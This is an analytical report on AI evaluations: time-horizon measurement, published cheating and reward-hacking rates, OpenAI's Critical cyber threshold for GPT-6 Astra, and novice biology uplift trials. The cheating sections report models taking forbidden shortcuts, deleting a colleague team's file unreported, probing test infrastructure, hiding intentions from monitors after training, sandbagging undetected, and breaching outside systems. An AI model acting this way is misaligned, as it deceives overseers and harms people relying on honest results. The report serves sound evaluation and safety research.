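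METR's analysis suggests that four-fifths of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and four-fifths of the estimates within a factor of four. The longest listed times are probably overestimates, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for the noise could lower the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 per cent, though METR is very unsure of the size of this effect. METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, but ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including them raises horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

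The choice of people to time may matter even more. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own software problems, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The models did as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours and an experienced team member less.

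METR's main reply is that these errors make single values unreliable but not the trend. The longest tasks take roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even an error of a factor of two or three in the human times has little effect on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reply is weaker if the error grows with task length. Tom Cunningham, who works at METR, has pointed out that systematic mistakes in the estimates for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

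The measure's construct validity is also uncertain, because human time may be a poor guide to a task's difficulty for a model even when METR measures that time perfectly. Nguyen and Fithian used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty rises with human time, without assuming the shape of the relationship. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of time. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters for recent models, some of which have 80 per cent horizons in or near that flat range.

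### Clean tasks and real work

Each of METR's tasks has clear instructions, needs no knowledge of earlier work and has an answer that a program can check. Most jobs, however, involve other people, shifting goals and results whose quality is debatable. Witkin concludes that the measure is almost useless for judging whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

METR accepts much of the premise. Horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program runs tests on it. Kwa and colleagues also rated the longer tasks on 16 features of messy work, such as scarce resources and a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. Even the messier tasks were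 scored automatically, so it is unclear whether the same is true of ordinary jobs.

Internal company data allow a rougher but more realistic check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. If we use the geometric mean of each range's endpoints (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and fit METR's curve, the task length at which the agents would succeed half the time is about 2.2 hours. That is a fifth of the lowest of METR's three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from several months earlier.

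In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such figures as evidence that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. The gap is real, but messiness may not explain all of it. If OpenAI estimated how long its own researchers would need, its estimates are for people who know the code, and the difference in speed between contractors and maintainers could alone account for a factor of five.

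Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon on internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts imply. However, OpenAI's March figures of 23 and 13 per cent put the 50 per cent horizon at roughly 50 minutes that month. At that starting point, the 50 per cent horizon would have doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend. The March value lies well outside the range of the data, so both conclusions are uncertain.

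METR has most recently responded by changing the tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they also write in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

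## Rates of cheating on tests

METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. Other testers now measure the cheating itself, because a model that takes forbidden shortcuts in a test may also take them in real use. Three organisations published cheating rates in 2026, ranging from 0.8 to 78 per cent, partly because they define cheating differently.

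### Three definitions

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, defines cheating as going outside the scope of the task or breaking an explicit rule in order to reach the goal by a route that the task should not permit. AISI applied this definition to its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. Because these tests require hacking, only the stated limits distinguish a legitimate solution from a violation. A second language model, the monitor, reads each run and records whether the tested model tried to cheat at any point, successfully or not.

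All five models that AISI tested tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* also reports 475 runs per model. If the runs are independent, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates, but it could explain the gaps between models next to each other in the ranking.

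AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts. They are lower bounds only if the monitor misses more cheating attempts than it wrongly reports. False alarms matter as much at these low rates as they do at low attack success rates, and AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce them.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, uses a broader definition in a benchmark released in September. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as cheating if it violates the expectation of honest work that the assignment implies, even if nobody has stated a rule. The paper compares this to a job interview, where the interviewer need not list every forbidden act. The benchmark has ten categories, including mathematical research, business documents, board games and software repair. In most of them, a clue in the working files leads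 to an answer that someone else has supposedly produced. The model may find the clue without cheating, but opening the answer usually counts as cheating, even if the model then discards it or tells the user. Depending on the task, a language model or a classifier of recorded actions judges each run against a written list of acts.

The overall score is the average of ten category scores. Nine are cheating rates, and the tenth, for sycophancy, measures how far a model shifts its probability estimates towards a user's stated views or interests. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11 per cent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 39, Claude Fable 5.1 46, GPT-6 Astra 47, and the other five models between 70 and 78. The average can hide large differences between categories, since Fable 5.1 cheated in 2 per cent of board games but in every business assignment. The results changed soon after release. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas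 quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported at the launch that no model scored below 48.2 per cent, but four do in the later results.

The third measure is part of the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which also tests for prompt injection. It covers reward hacking, which Gray Swan (2026) defines as exploiting weaknesses in objectives or evaluation criteria to get a favourable outcome without completing the intended task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. A run counts as reward hacking if the agent tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.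 Neither Faisal nor iAfrica reports who judged the runs or how explicitly the agents' instructions stated the boundaries.

GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate on the tracker, 0.8 per cent, followed by three more OpenAI models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 both had rates of 4.1 per cent, and Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 per cent. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8 per cent. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. If each scenario has a single variant, each model had 125 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in one of them. Its 95 per cent interval would then reach about 4.4 per cent, so its lead over Opus 5.5 could be due to chance.

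### Models that appear in two of the tests

Four models have published results on both CheatBench and Gray Swan's tracker. The CheatBench figure for Claude Opus 5 comes from a separate comparison that leaves out sycophancy.

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.8% | 14.1% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 62.8% | 1.2 |
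| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% | 1.5 |

The models rank in mostly the same order on both tests. Opus 5.5 cheats least, Opus 5 comes second, and the other two cheat far more, in a different order on each test. The ratio between a model's two rates varies from 1.2 to 3.5, so no fixed factor converts one rate into the other. Four models are too few to show that the rankings would agree for others.

The two tests' results are less consistent for OpenAI's Astra models. GPT-6 Astra cheated about four times as often as Opus 5.5 on CheatBench, while GPT-6.2 Astra cheated about a fifth as often as Opus 5.5 on the tracker. The newer version may cheat less, but a difference in how the two tests present their rules could also explain the reversal.

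AISI's results are harder to compare with the others because none of the five models it tested has an overall score in CheatBench's main results or a rate in Faisal's account of the tracker. In AISI's tests, both Anthropic models cheated less than all three OpenAI models, but on the tracker, OpenAI's models have the four lowest rates. A buyer therefore cannot infer from one test which company's models cheat least in general.

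### Why the levels differ

Telling a model not to cheat can change its cheating rate more than switching to a different model. Phan and colleagues reran four models with one of two reminders added to the CheatBench prompts. The board-game category covered only chess in this experiment, so the original scores can differ slightly from the main results.

| Model | Original prompt | "Don't cheat!" | "Submit your own work" |
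|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.0% | 13.1% | 16.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 36.7% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 58.9% | 79.6% |

GPT-6 Astra scores well below 11 per cent with either reminder, whereas Opus 5.5 scored 11 per cent without a reminder. If Gray Swan's scenarios state their boundaries clearly, an Astra model could lead the tracker without being any more honest than the version CAIS tested.

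A general reminder sometimes works better than a specific rule. CheatBench includes mock arithmetic interviews that already forbid computing with code, and GPT-6 Astra cheated in every one. Adding "Don't cheat!" reduced the cheating rate to 5 per cent. Phan and colleagues suggest that an explicit prohibition also signals that someone may be checking, which could explain part of the effect.

Instructions also matter in cybersecurity tests. For *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 tasks from the Cybench benchmark. The models cheated in 33.0 per cent of runs without a warning and in 8.5 per cent with the strictest warning, which listed forbidden acts and threatened automatic failure. The lower figure falls within AISI's range for tasks with stated rules, although the models and tasks differ. The warnings increased cheating in four models, and the cheating that remained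 shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) also reports an increase in cheating, from 80 to 95 per cent, when the instructions asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended.

An auditor's definition of cheating can affect the measured rate as much as the prompt does. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1 per cent of successful runs without a warning. An earlier audit of Cybench found it in 3.4 per cent of successful runs, and a US government audit found it in 0.3 per cent of all logs. The full version of *Every Model Cheats* explains that its method covers more models and counts failed attempts and probing of the infrastructure. The method also flags a web search if the query shows that the model intended to find the answer, even if the model never downloads one.

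Models also cheat more on tasks they can't solve honestly. In one CheatBench task, a model has to count the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle by eye, but the checker rejects the true count and accepts only a planted number. A model that works honestly keeps failing, and it can still cheat. Phan and colleagues try to make success look possible, because an obviously impossible task leaves a model unsure what the user wants. When they changed one sentence of another researcher's chess test so that it no longer asked the model to beat the best chess programs, GPT-6 Astra's cheating fell from 90 to 15 per cent of 20 games. AISI's most extreme case also involved an unsolvable task, which staff had accidentally misconfigured. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, and set off a security alert.

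The software around a model also affects how often it cheats. Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6 per cent across nine CheatBench categories in Meta's own agent software and 96.6 per cent in a general-purpose alternative. The averages for most of the other five models in that comparison changed much less.

These differences also affect whether cheating seems to grow with capability. AISI saw no clear trend among its five models. On CheatBench, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than recent models and acted on fewer of those they found. A test like this, in which the model first has to find the opportunity to cheat, partly measures skill at searching. A blog post from the American standards agency NIST describes research with deliberately impossible tasks, on which more capable models generally cheated more.

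Automated judges are probably a smaller problem where cheating is clearly defined. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating on programming tasks and found that a language model was highly effective in unambiguous cases. AISI reduces ambiguity by stating rules, and CAIS by listing the acts that count as cheating. But people can still dispute the CAIS list. Someone who would have let the agent consult a colleague's file will not regard opening it as cheating, even if the judge accurately records that the agent did so.

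### Asking the model whether it cheated

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated would take much less work than reading everything it did. AISI tried this and found that models did not consistently admit to cheating. They described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of cases. Often they acknowledged the action but said it was permitted, which AISI thinks may reflect genuine misunderstanding.

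Self-reports combine how often a model cheats with how often it recognises and admits that it cheated. Suppose model A cheats in 14 per cent of runs and admits it in half of those, while model B cheats in 8 per cent and always admits it. Their self-reported rates would be 7 and 8 per cent, so A would look slightly better. Rewarding a low self-reported rate would favour models that deny cheating.

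A model's stated principles are also an unreliable guide to whether it will cheat. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that models disavowed cheating strategies when asked about them, yet used them on METR's tasks. In a CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 had seven protein designs rejected, wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, and then opened the file in its next step.

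The reasoning a model writes while working is also incomplete evidence. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87 per cent of cases where it cheated, because it decides for each action whether to write any. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40 per cent of cases. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated them.

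### When the cheating rate becomes a target

When a developer trains a model to lower its cheating rate, the model may cheat less or may just cheat in ways that are harder to detect. Leaving false alarms aside, the measured rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of cheating that the judge detects. Suppose a model cheats in 10 per cent of runs and the judge detects 90 per cent of those, for a measured rate of 9 per cent. After further training, the model cheats in 8 per cent of runs but the judge detects only 25 per cent of those, so the measured rate is 2 per cent. The measured rate has fallen by more than three-quarters, although the model cheats only a fifth less often.

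Developers have seen training produce this kind of concealment. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model for writing about its intention to misbehave did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the model to hide its intentions. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, warns in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that models can learn during training that evading monitors is the most efficient way to earn reward. Phan and colleagues mention that Anthropic rolled back a training run after its agents learned to satisfy a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

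Training may remove bad behaviour only in the settings that the developer checks. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had also become deceptive. After further training with human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when programming. A developer who tested it only in conversation could have concluded that the training had worked. In the same experiment, strict warnings against cheating during training made the model misbehave more in other ways, while telling it that cheating was allowed reduced this misbehaviour. A warning that lowers the rate of cheating during a test can therefore do harm if a developer uses it in training.

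On CheatBench, the cheating rate was higher in runs where the model voiced a suspicion that its honesty was being tested (74.6 per cent) than in other runs (62.3 per cent). This is weak evidence against the idea that models behave well whenever they suspect such a test. It is weak because finding the planted clue may both make the model suspicious and give it the chance to cheat, and because the comparison misses any suspicion the model did not write down.

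Developers also have a commercial reason to lower their cheating rates. IT Brew presents CheatBench scores to companies choosing a model and calls Opus 5.5 the most trustworthy. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes its tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. Competition might reduce cheating, but it encourages companies to advertise whichever test suits them. Anthropic can truthfully claim the lowest rate on CheatBench, and OpenAI can claim the lowest on Gray Swan's tracker. Gray Swan has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though Faisal notes that it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

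Developers could train their models on CheatBench's traps, as they could with public refusal benchmarks. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that a model did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planned. A fall in the rate is better evidence that a model cheats less if it also appears on unpublished tasks with different opportunities, and if people who read the runs find the same fall as the automated judge.

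## The written threshold for critical cyber capability

Large developers' rules for deciding whether to restrict a model often depend on a written description of what the model can do, rather than on numbers such as time horizons and cheating rates. Someone then has to decide whether the test results fit the description. In 2026 OpenAI concluded for the first time that a model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level in its safety rules.

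### The words of the threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Its purpose is to prevent severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two levels, High and Critical.

In cybersecurity, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

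A model can reach Critical in either of two ways. The first is to find flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about (zero-days) and write working code or methods to take advantage of them (exploits) "without human intervention", at every level of severity and in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

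A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Much therefore depends on words that reasonable people could read differently.

| Words in the Critical level | A narrow reading, which few models meet | A broad reading, which more models meet |
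|---|---|---|
| "hardened" | Every available defence is on and staff are watching | The product has its normal modern protections |
| "many" systems | Dozens of unrelated systems | A few systems of different kinds |
| "critical" systems | Power grids, hospitals and banks | Any software on which very many people rely |
| "of all severity levels" | Exploits at every level in each system | Exploits that include the most severe |
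| "without human intervention" | Nobody touches the run after setting the goal | Nobody directs each step |
| "novel" strategies | Methods that no attacker has used before | New combinations of known methods |

OpenAI's summary of the rule in *Path to Astra* (2026) is looser than the rule itself. It describes "well-protected systems" and a model that works "without a person guiding each step". A test in which an expert stepped in twice would fit that summary but not the rule's phrase "without human intervention".

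OpenAI first runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen in advance to signal that a model may have reached a capability level. A high score can prompt experts to investigate further. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and makes a recommendation that the company's leaders accept or reject.

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, proposes a more mechanical procedure. A model is run repeatedly on tasks of increasing difficulty, and its capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate falls to a preset figure, such as 10 per cent. METR's time horizon works similarly, but uses a cut-off of 50 per cent and measures difficulty by how long a task takes humans. Someone still has to decide which difficulty is dangerous, and Irregular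 leaves that to a separate analysis of who might attack what.

### Google's wording

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines "Critical Capability Levels", including one for cyberattacks. A model reaches the cyberattack level if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI.

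OpenAI defines its Critical level by what the model does, whereas Google defines its level by the effect on the world. A model that could not complete an attack alone, but made thousands of mediocre criminals much more effective, might reach Google's level and stay below OpenAI's. The reverse could happen if a model found unknown flaws in many systems and defenders used it to repair them before anyone attacked. Google's level is harder to test because expected harm also depends on how criminals and defenders behave.

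The thresholds also have different consequences. Google requires misuse safeguards for a model that reaches its cyber threshold only if the model is released externally, while OpenAI's rules for Critical models apply during development. The two companies therefore do not mean the same thing by "critical."

Google also sets "alert thresholds" below each level, to give warning before a model reaches it. Google assesses a model more closely once it crosses one. If Google then decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the level, it may move the alert threshold. It may also adjust the thresholds if fast progress means they no longer leave enough margin. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

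### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI had been erring on the side of caution before Astra. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), it was planning in December 2025 as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and experts' views, but gave no scores. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

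On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still said only that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that day that OpenAI had determined that Astra posed a Critical risk, but OpenAI did not make that designation until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

The announcement reported a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, into working exploits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the model has five attempts at each flaw and gets full marks for that flaw if any attempt succeeds completely, so a perfect score doesn't mean that every attempt worked. OpenAI also suspects that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw supplied, then recalled another known flaw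 and used that instead.

Even without this problem, ExploitBench would provide little evidence about the Critical level, which concerns unknown flaws. OpenAI's newer set of 20 serious V8 flaws, all disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, is better evidence that the model was not just remembering. Astra did far better on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws during the test.

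The evidence closest to the threshold's wording came from expert-led tests, in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working exploits. Concluding from these two products that Astra can break into "many" critical systems is a judgement, though a reasonable one, since browsers and operating systems are among the better-defended kinds of software. *Path to Astra* doesn't say how much the experts helped or which of the two Critical conditions the model met.

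In the same system card, OpenAI relies more directly on scores for biology. It ran four tests related to the Critical level, each with a provisional numerical threshold informed by expert opinion. Astra crossed none of these thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in that area.

### Release at the Critical level

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after designating it Critical. The framework allows this because the level describes what the model can do before safeguards, while release depends on whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI judged that they did. It initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that the safeguards might also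 interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra also relied on both test scores and judgement. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters and account checks would have to stop the remaining 8.5 per cent. In another evaluation, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. Six days after release, OpenAI amended the system card to stress that the absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

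### What "cannot rule out" changes

When the evidence about a model's danger is unclear, a developer may carry on under a rule that applies only once someone has shown that the model is dangerous, but must take precautions under a rule that applies whenever the developer cannot rule out the danger. The two rules have the same effect for obviously weak and obviously dangerous models, but different effects for all those in between, as Astra was in August.

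The choice between them depends on the costs of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability, M the cost of treating a dangerous model as safe, and U the cost of restricting a safe one. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × U, or

p > U / (U + M)

If missing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as restricting a safe one, the developer should restrict the model once p exceeds 5 per cent. Waiting until p reaches 95 per cent would make sense only if restricting a safe model were 19 times as bad as missing a dangerous one. For a capability that could cause damage on the scale the framework describes, the first assumption is much more plausible.

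The rule also changes developers' incentive to test well. If a developer may continue until someone proves danger, a weak test helps it, because the test will probably find nothing. Under "cannot rule out", the precautions stay in place after a weak test because the question is still open, provided that the developer admits the test was weak.

No finite number of tests can completely rule out a capability, however, so the rule needs a stated level of confidence. OpenAI's framework doesn't use the phrase "cannot rule out" in its Critical cyber level. It calls for extra safeguards on models that have reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. Google does use the phrase in one of its levels, which covers models that might evade oversight and undermine human control.

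### Ten runs on a simulated network

One way to test a model against such a threshold is to have it attack a simulated network from start to finish. AISI uses a simulation with 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026, a later version did so in 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

Ten runs leave wide margins of error. If the runs are independent, the exact 95 per cent confidence intervals are:

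| Completed runs | Observed rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7 to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26 to 88% |

The results do not establish that the later version of Mythos Preview was better. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 per cent, the average of the two results, they would still differ by at least three successful runs about 26 per cent of the time. The tie between the first version and GPT-5.5 also does not show that they were equally capable, since each true rate could lie almost anywhere between 7 and 65 per cent.

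Ten runs can show whether a model can complete the network at all, because one success is enough. An attacker who can keep trying would have about a 50 per cent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, even if the true rate were at the bottom of the first interval. A result of 6 of 10 is clearly above Irregular's example cut-off of 10 per cent, but 3 of 10 is less certain because its interval includes the cut-off.

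Failures are much less informative. A model with a true success rate of 10 per cent would fail all ten runs 35 per cent of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1 per cent or more, with 95 per cent confidence, would take 299 failures in a row.

More runs would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show that the network represents the threshold. One condition for the Critical level refers to hardened targets and novel strategies, and the other requires finding unknown flaws in many systems. A model that completes one prepared network may only have found a route that the designers put there. AISI's counts are useful evidence of sustained autonomous work, but someone would still have to judge how closely the simulation resembles a well-defended organisation.

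### Gaming a verbal threshold

A developer can keep a model's results below a threshold by testing it badly. To prevent this, the framework calls for testing with the best available tools and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and it treats every result as a lower bound. Refusals alone can determine whether a score passes a threshold. On one biology test with an indicative threshold of 80 per cent, Astra scored 63 per cent, but 90 per cent when OpenAI counted refusals as successes.

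Models can also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the affected answers. The experiment shows that Astra can sandbag when instructed, but doesn't show whether it would do so unprompted. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

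An honest underestimate can also do damage. In July 2026, during a test, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

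A developer can read the threshold narrowly even when its model has strong test results. OpenAI could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many", or that tests led by experts involve human intervention. It chose the broader, more cautious reading, though the wording allowed either. A company under more commercial pressure could use the same evidence to defend the conclusion that its model had not reached the threshold.

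The remaining option is to change the rule. OpenAI's 2025 revision had already loosened one commitment. The company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025), but the revision allowed it to release models rated High if they had sufficient safeguards. It also let OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if OpenAI announced the change, stayed more protective than the rival and did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

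### The case for and against a rewrite

In August 2026, OpenAI said it would change the framework again, but it does not appear to have published a version later than April 2025, so there is no new wording of the Critical level to compare. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, describes changes in practice. The company now prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. It believes frontier models should train without live internet access. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

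There are good reasons to revise the document. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called itself a "living document", and its successor left the safeguards for Critical models to be specified later. Tests also become outdated quickly. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a capture-the-flag hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent three months later. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its internal capture-the-flag test because models had saturated it. The Hugging Face breach also happened before release, but the framework's High level focuses on safeguards for deployment.

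The objection is that OpenAI would be changing a rule just as it began to constrain the company. A threshold is useful to outsiders largely because the developer committed to it before seeing the results. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, yet it classified and released Astra under the existing text. It therefore decided what counted as adequate protection for a Critical model while preparing to release one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's post on the previous revision, found the new structure more sensible but complained that the sections on safeguards said little about how certain the company had to be that the safeguards worked.

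The law limits this freedom only indirectly. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that partly overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, to meet Californian and European requirements.

Replacing saturated tests or adding safeguards is easier to defend than raising the threshold or weakening its consequences once a model has reached it. OpenAI could show the difference by judging the next few models under both the old and new wording and publishing both results. If a model were Critical under the old wording but only High under the new, readers would know that the rule had changed and could ask why.

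## Trials of whether a model helps novices in biology

OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity describes what a model can do by itself, but companies' rules on biological weapons more often describe how much a model helps a person, which cannot be determined by testing the model alone. A METR (2026) post on lessons from a laboratory trial reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That score measures an output. A beginner who consults o3 still has to ask the right question, notice a wrong answer and have the manual skill to act on a right one. Whether people succeed more often with the model is an intermediate outcome, which testers can measure only by watching people try.

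### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Uplift is the difference in people's success with a model and without it. If p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ the rate in a comparison group, testers can report either of two figures:

difference = p₁ − p₀

ratio = p₁ / p₀

A rise in the success rate from 1 to 2 per cent and a rise from 40 to 80 per cent both have a ratio of 2, but among 1,000 people who try, the first adds 10 successes and the second adds 400. The ratio can't exceed 1/p₀, where p₀ is the success rate without the model, so a model can't double the success rate on a task that most people manage without it.

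Both figures depend on what the comparison group may use. Suppose 18 per cent of novices complete a task with a new model.

| Comparison group has | Success rate without the new model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 2% | 16 points | 9 |
| The internet | 10% | 8 points | 1.8 |
| The internet and last year's model | 15% | 3 points | 1.2 |

Companies measure a model's help against different baselines. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) collects the wording its members used in May 2025. OpenAI compared a model with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with other publicly available research or tools. If the baseline is updated each year, a growing danger can go unnoticed, because each new model may add only a little to the one before. A fixed year avoids this, but the Forum thinks it may prove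 too inflexible in the long run and considers the right baseline an open question.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group, of 77 people, could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous topics. The other 76 could use the internet, but the researchers blocked AI tools.

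Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone, with low-risk materials, on five tasks that together simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

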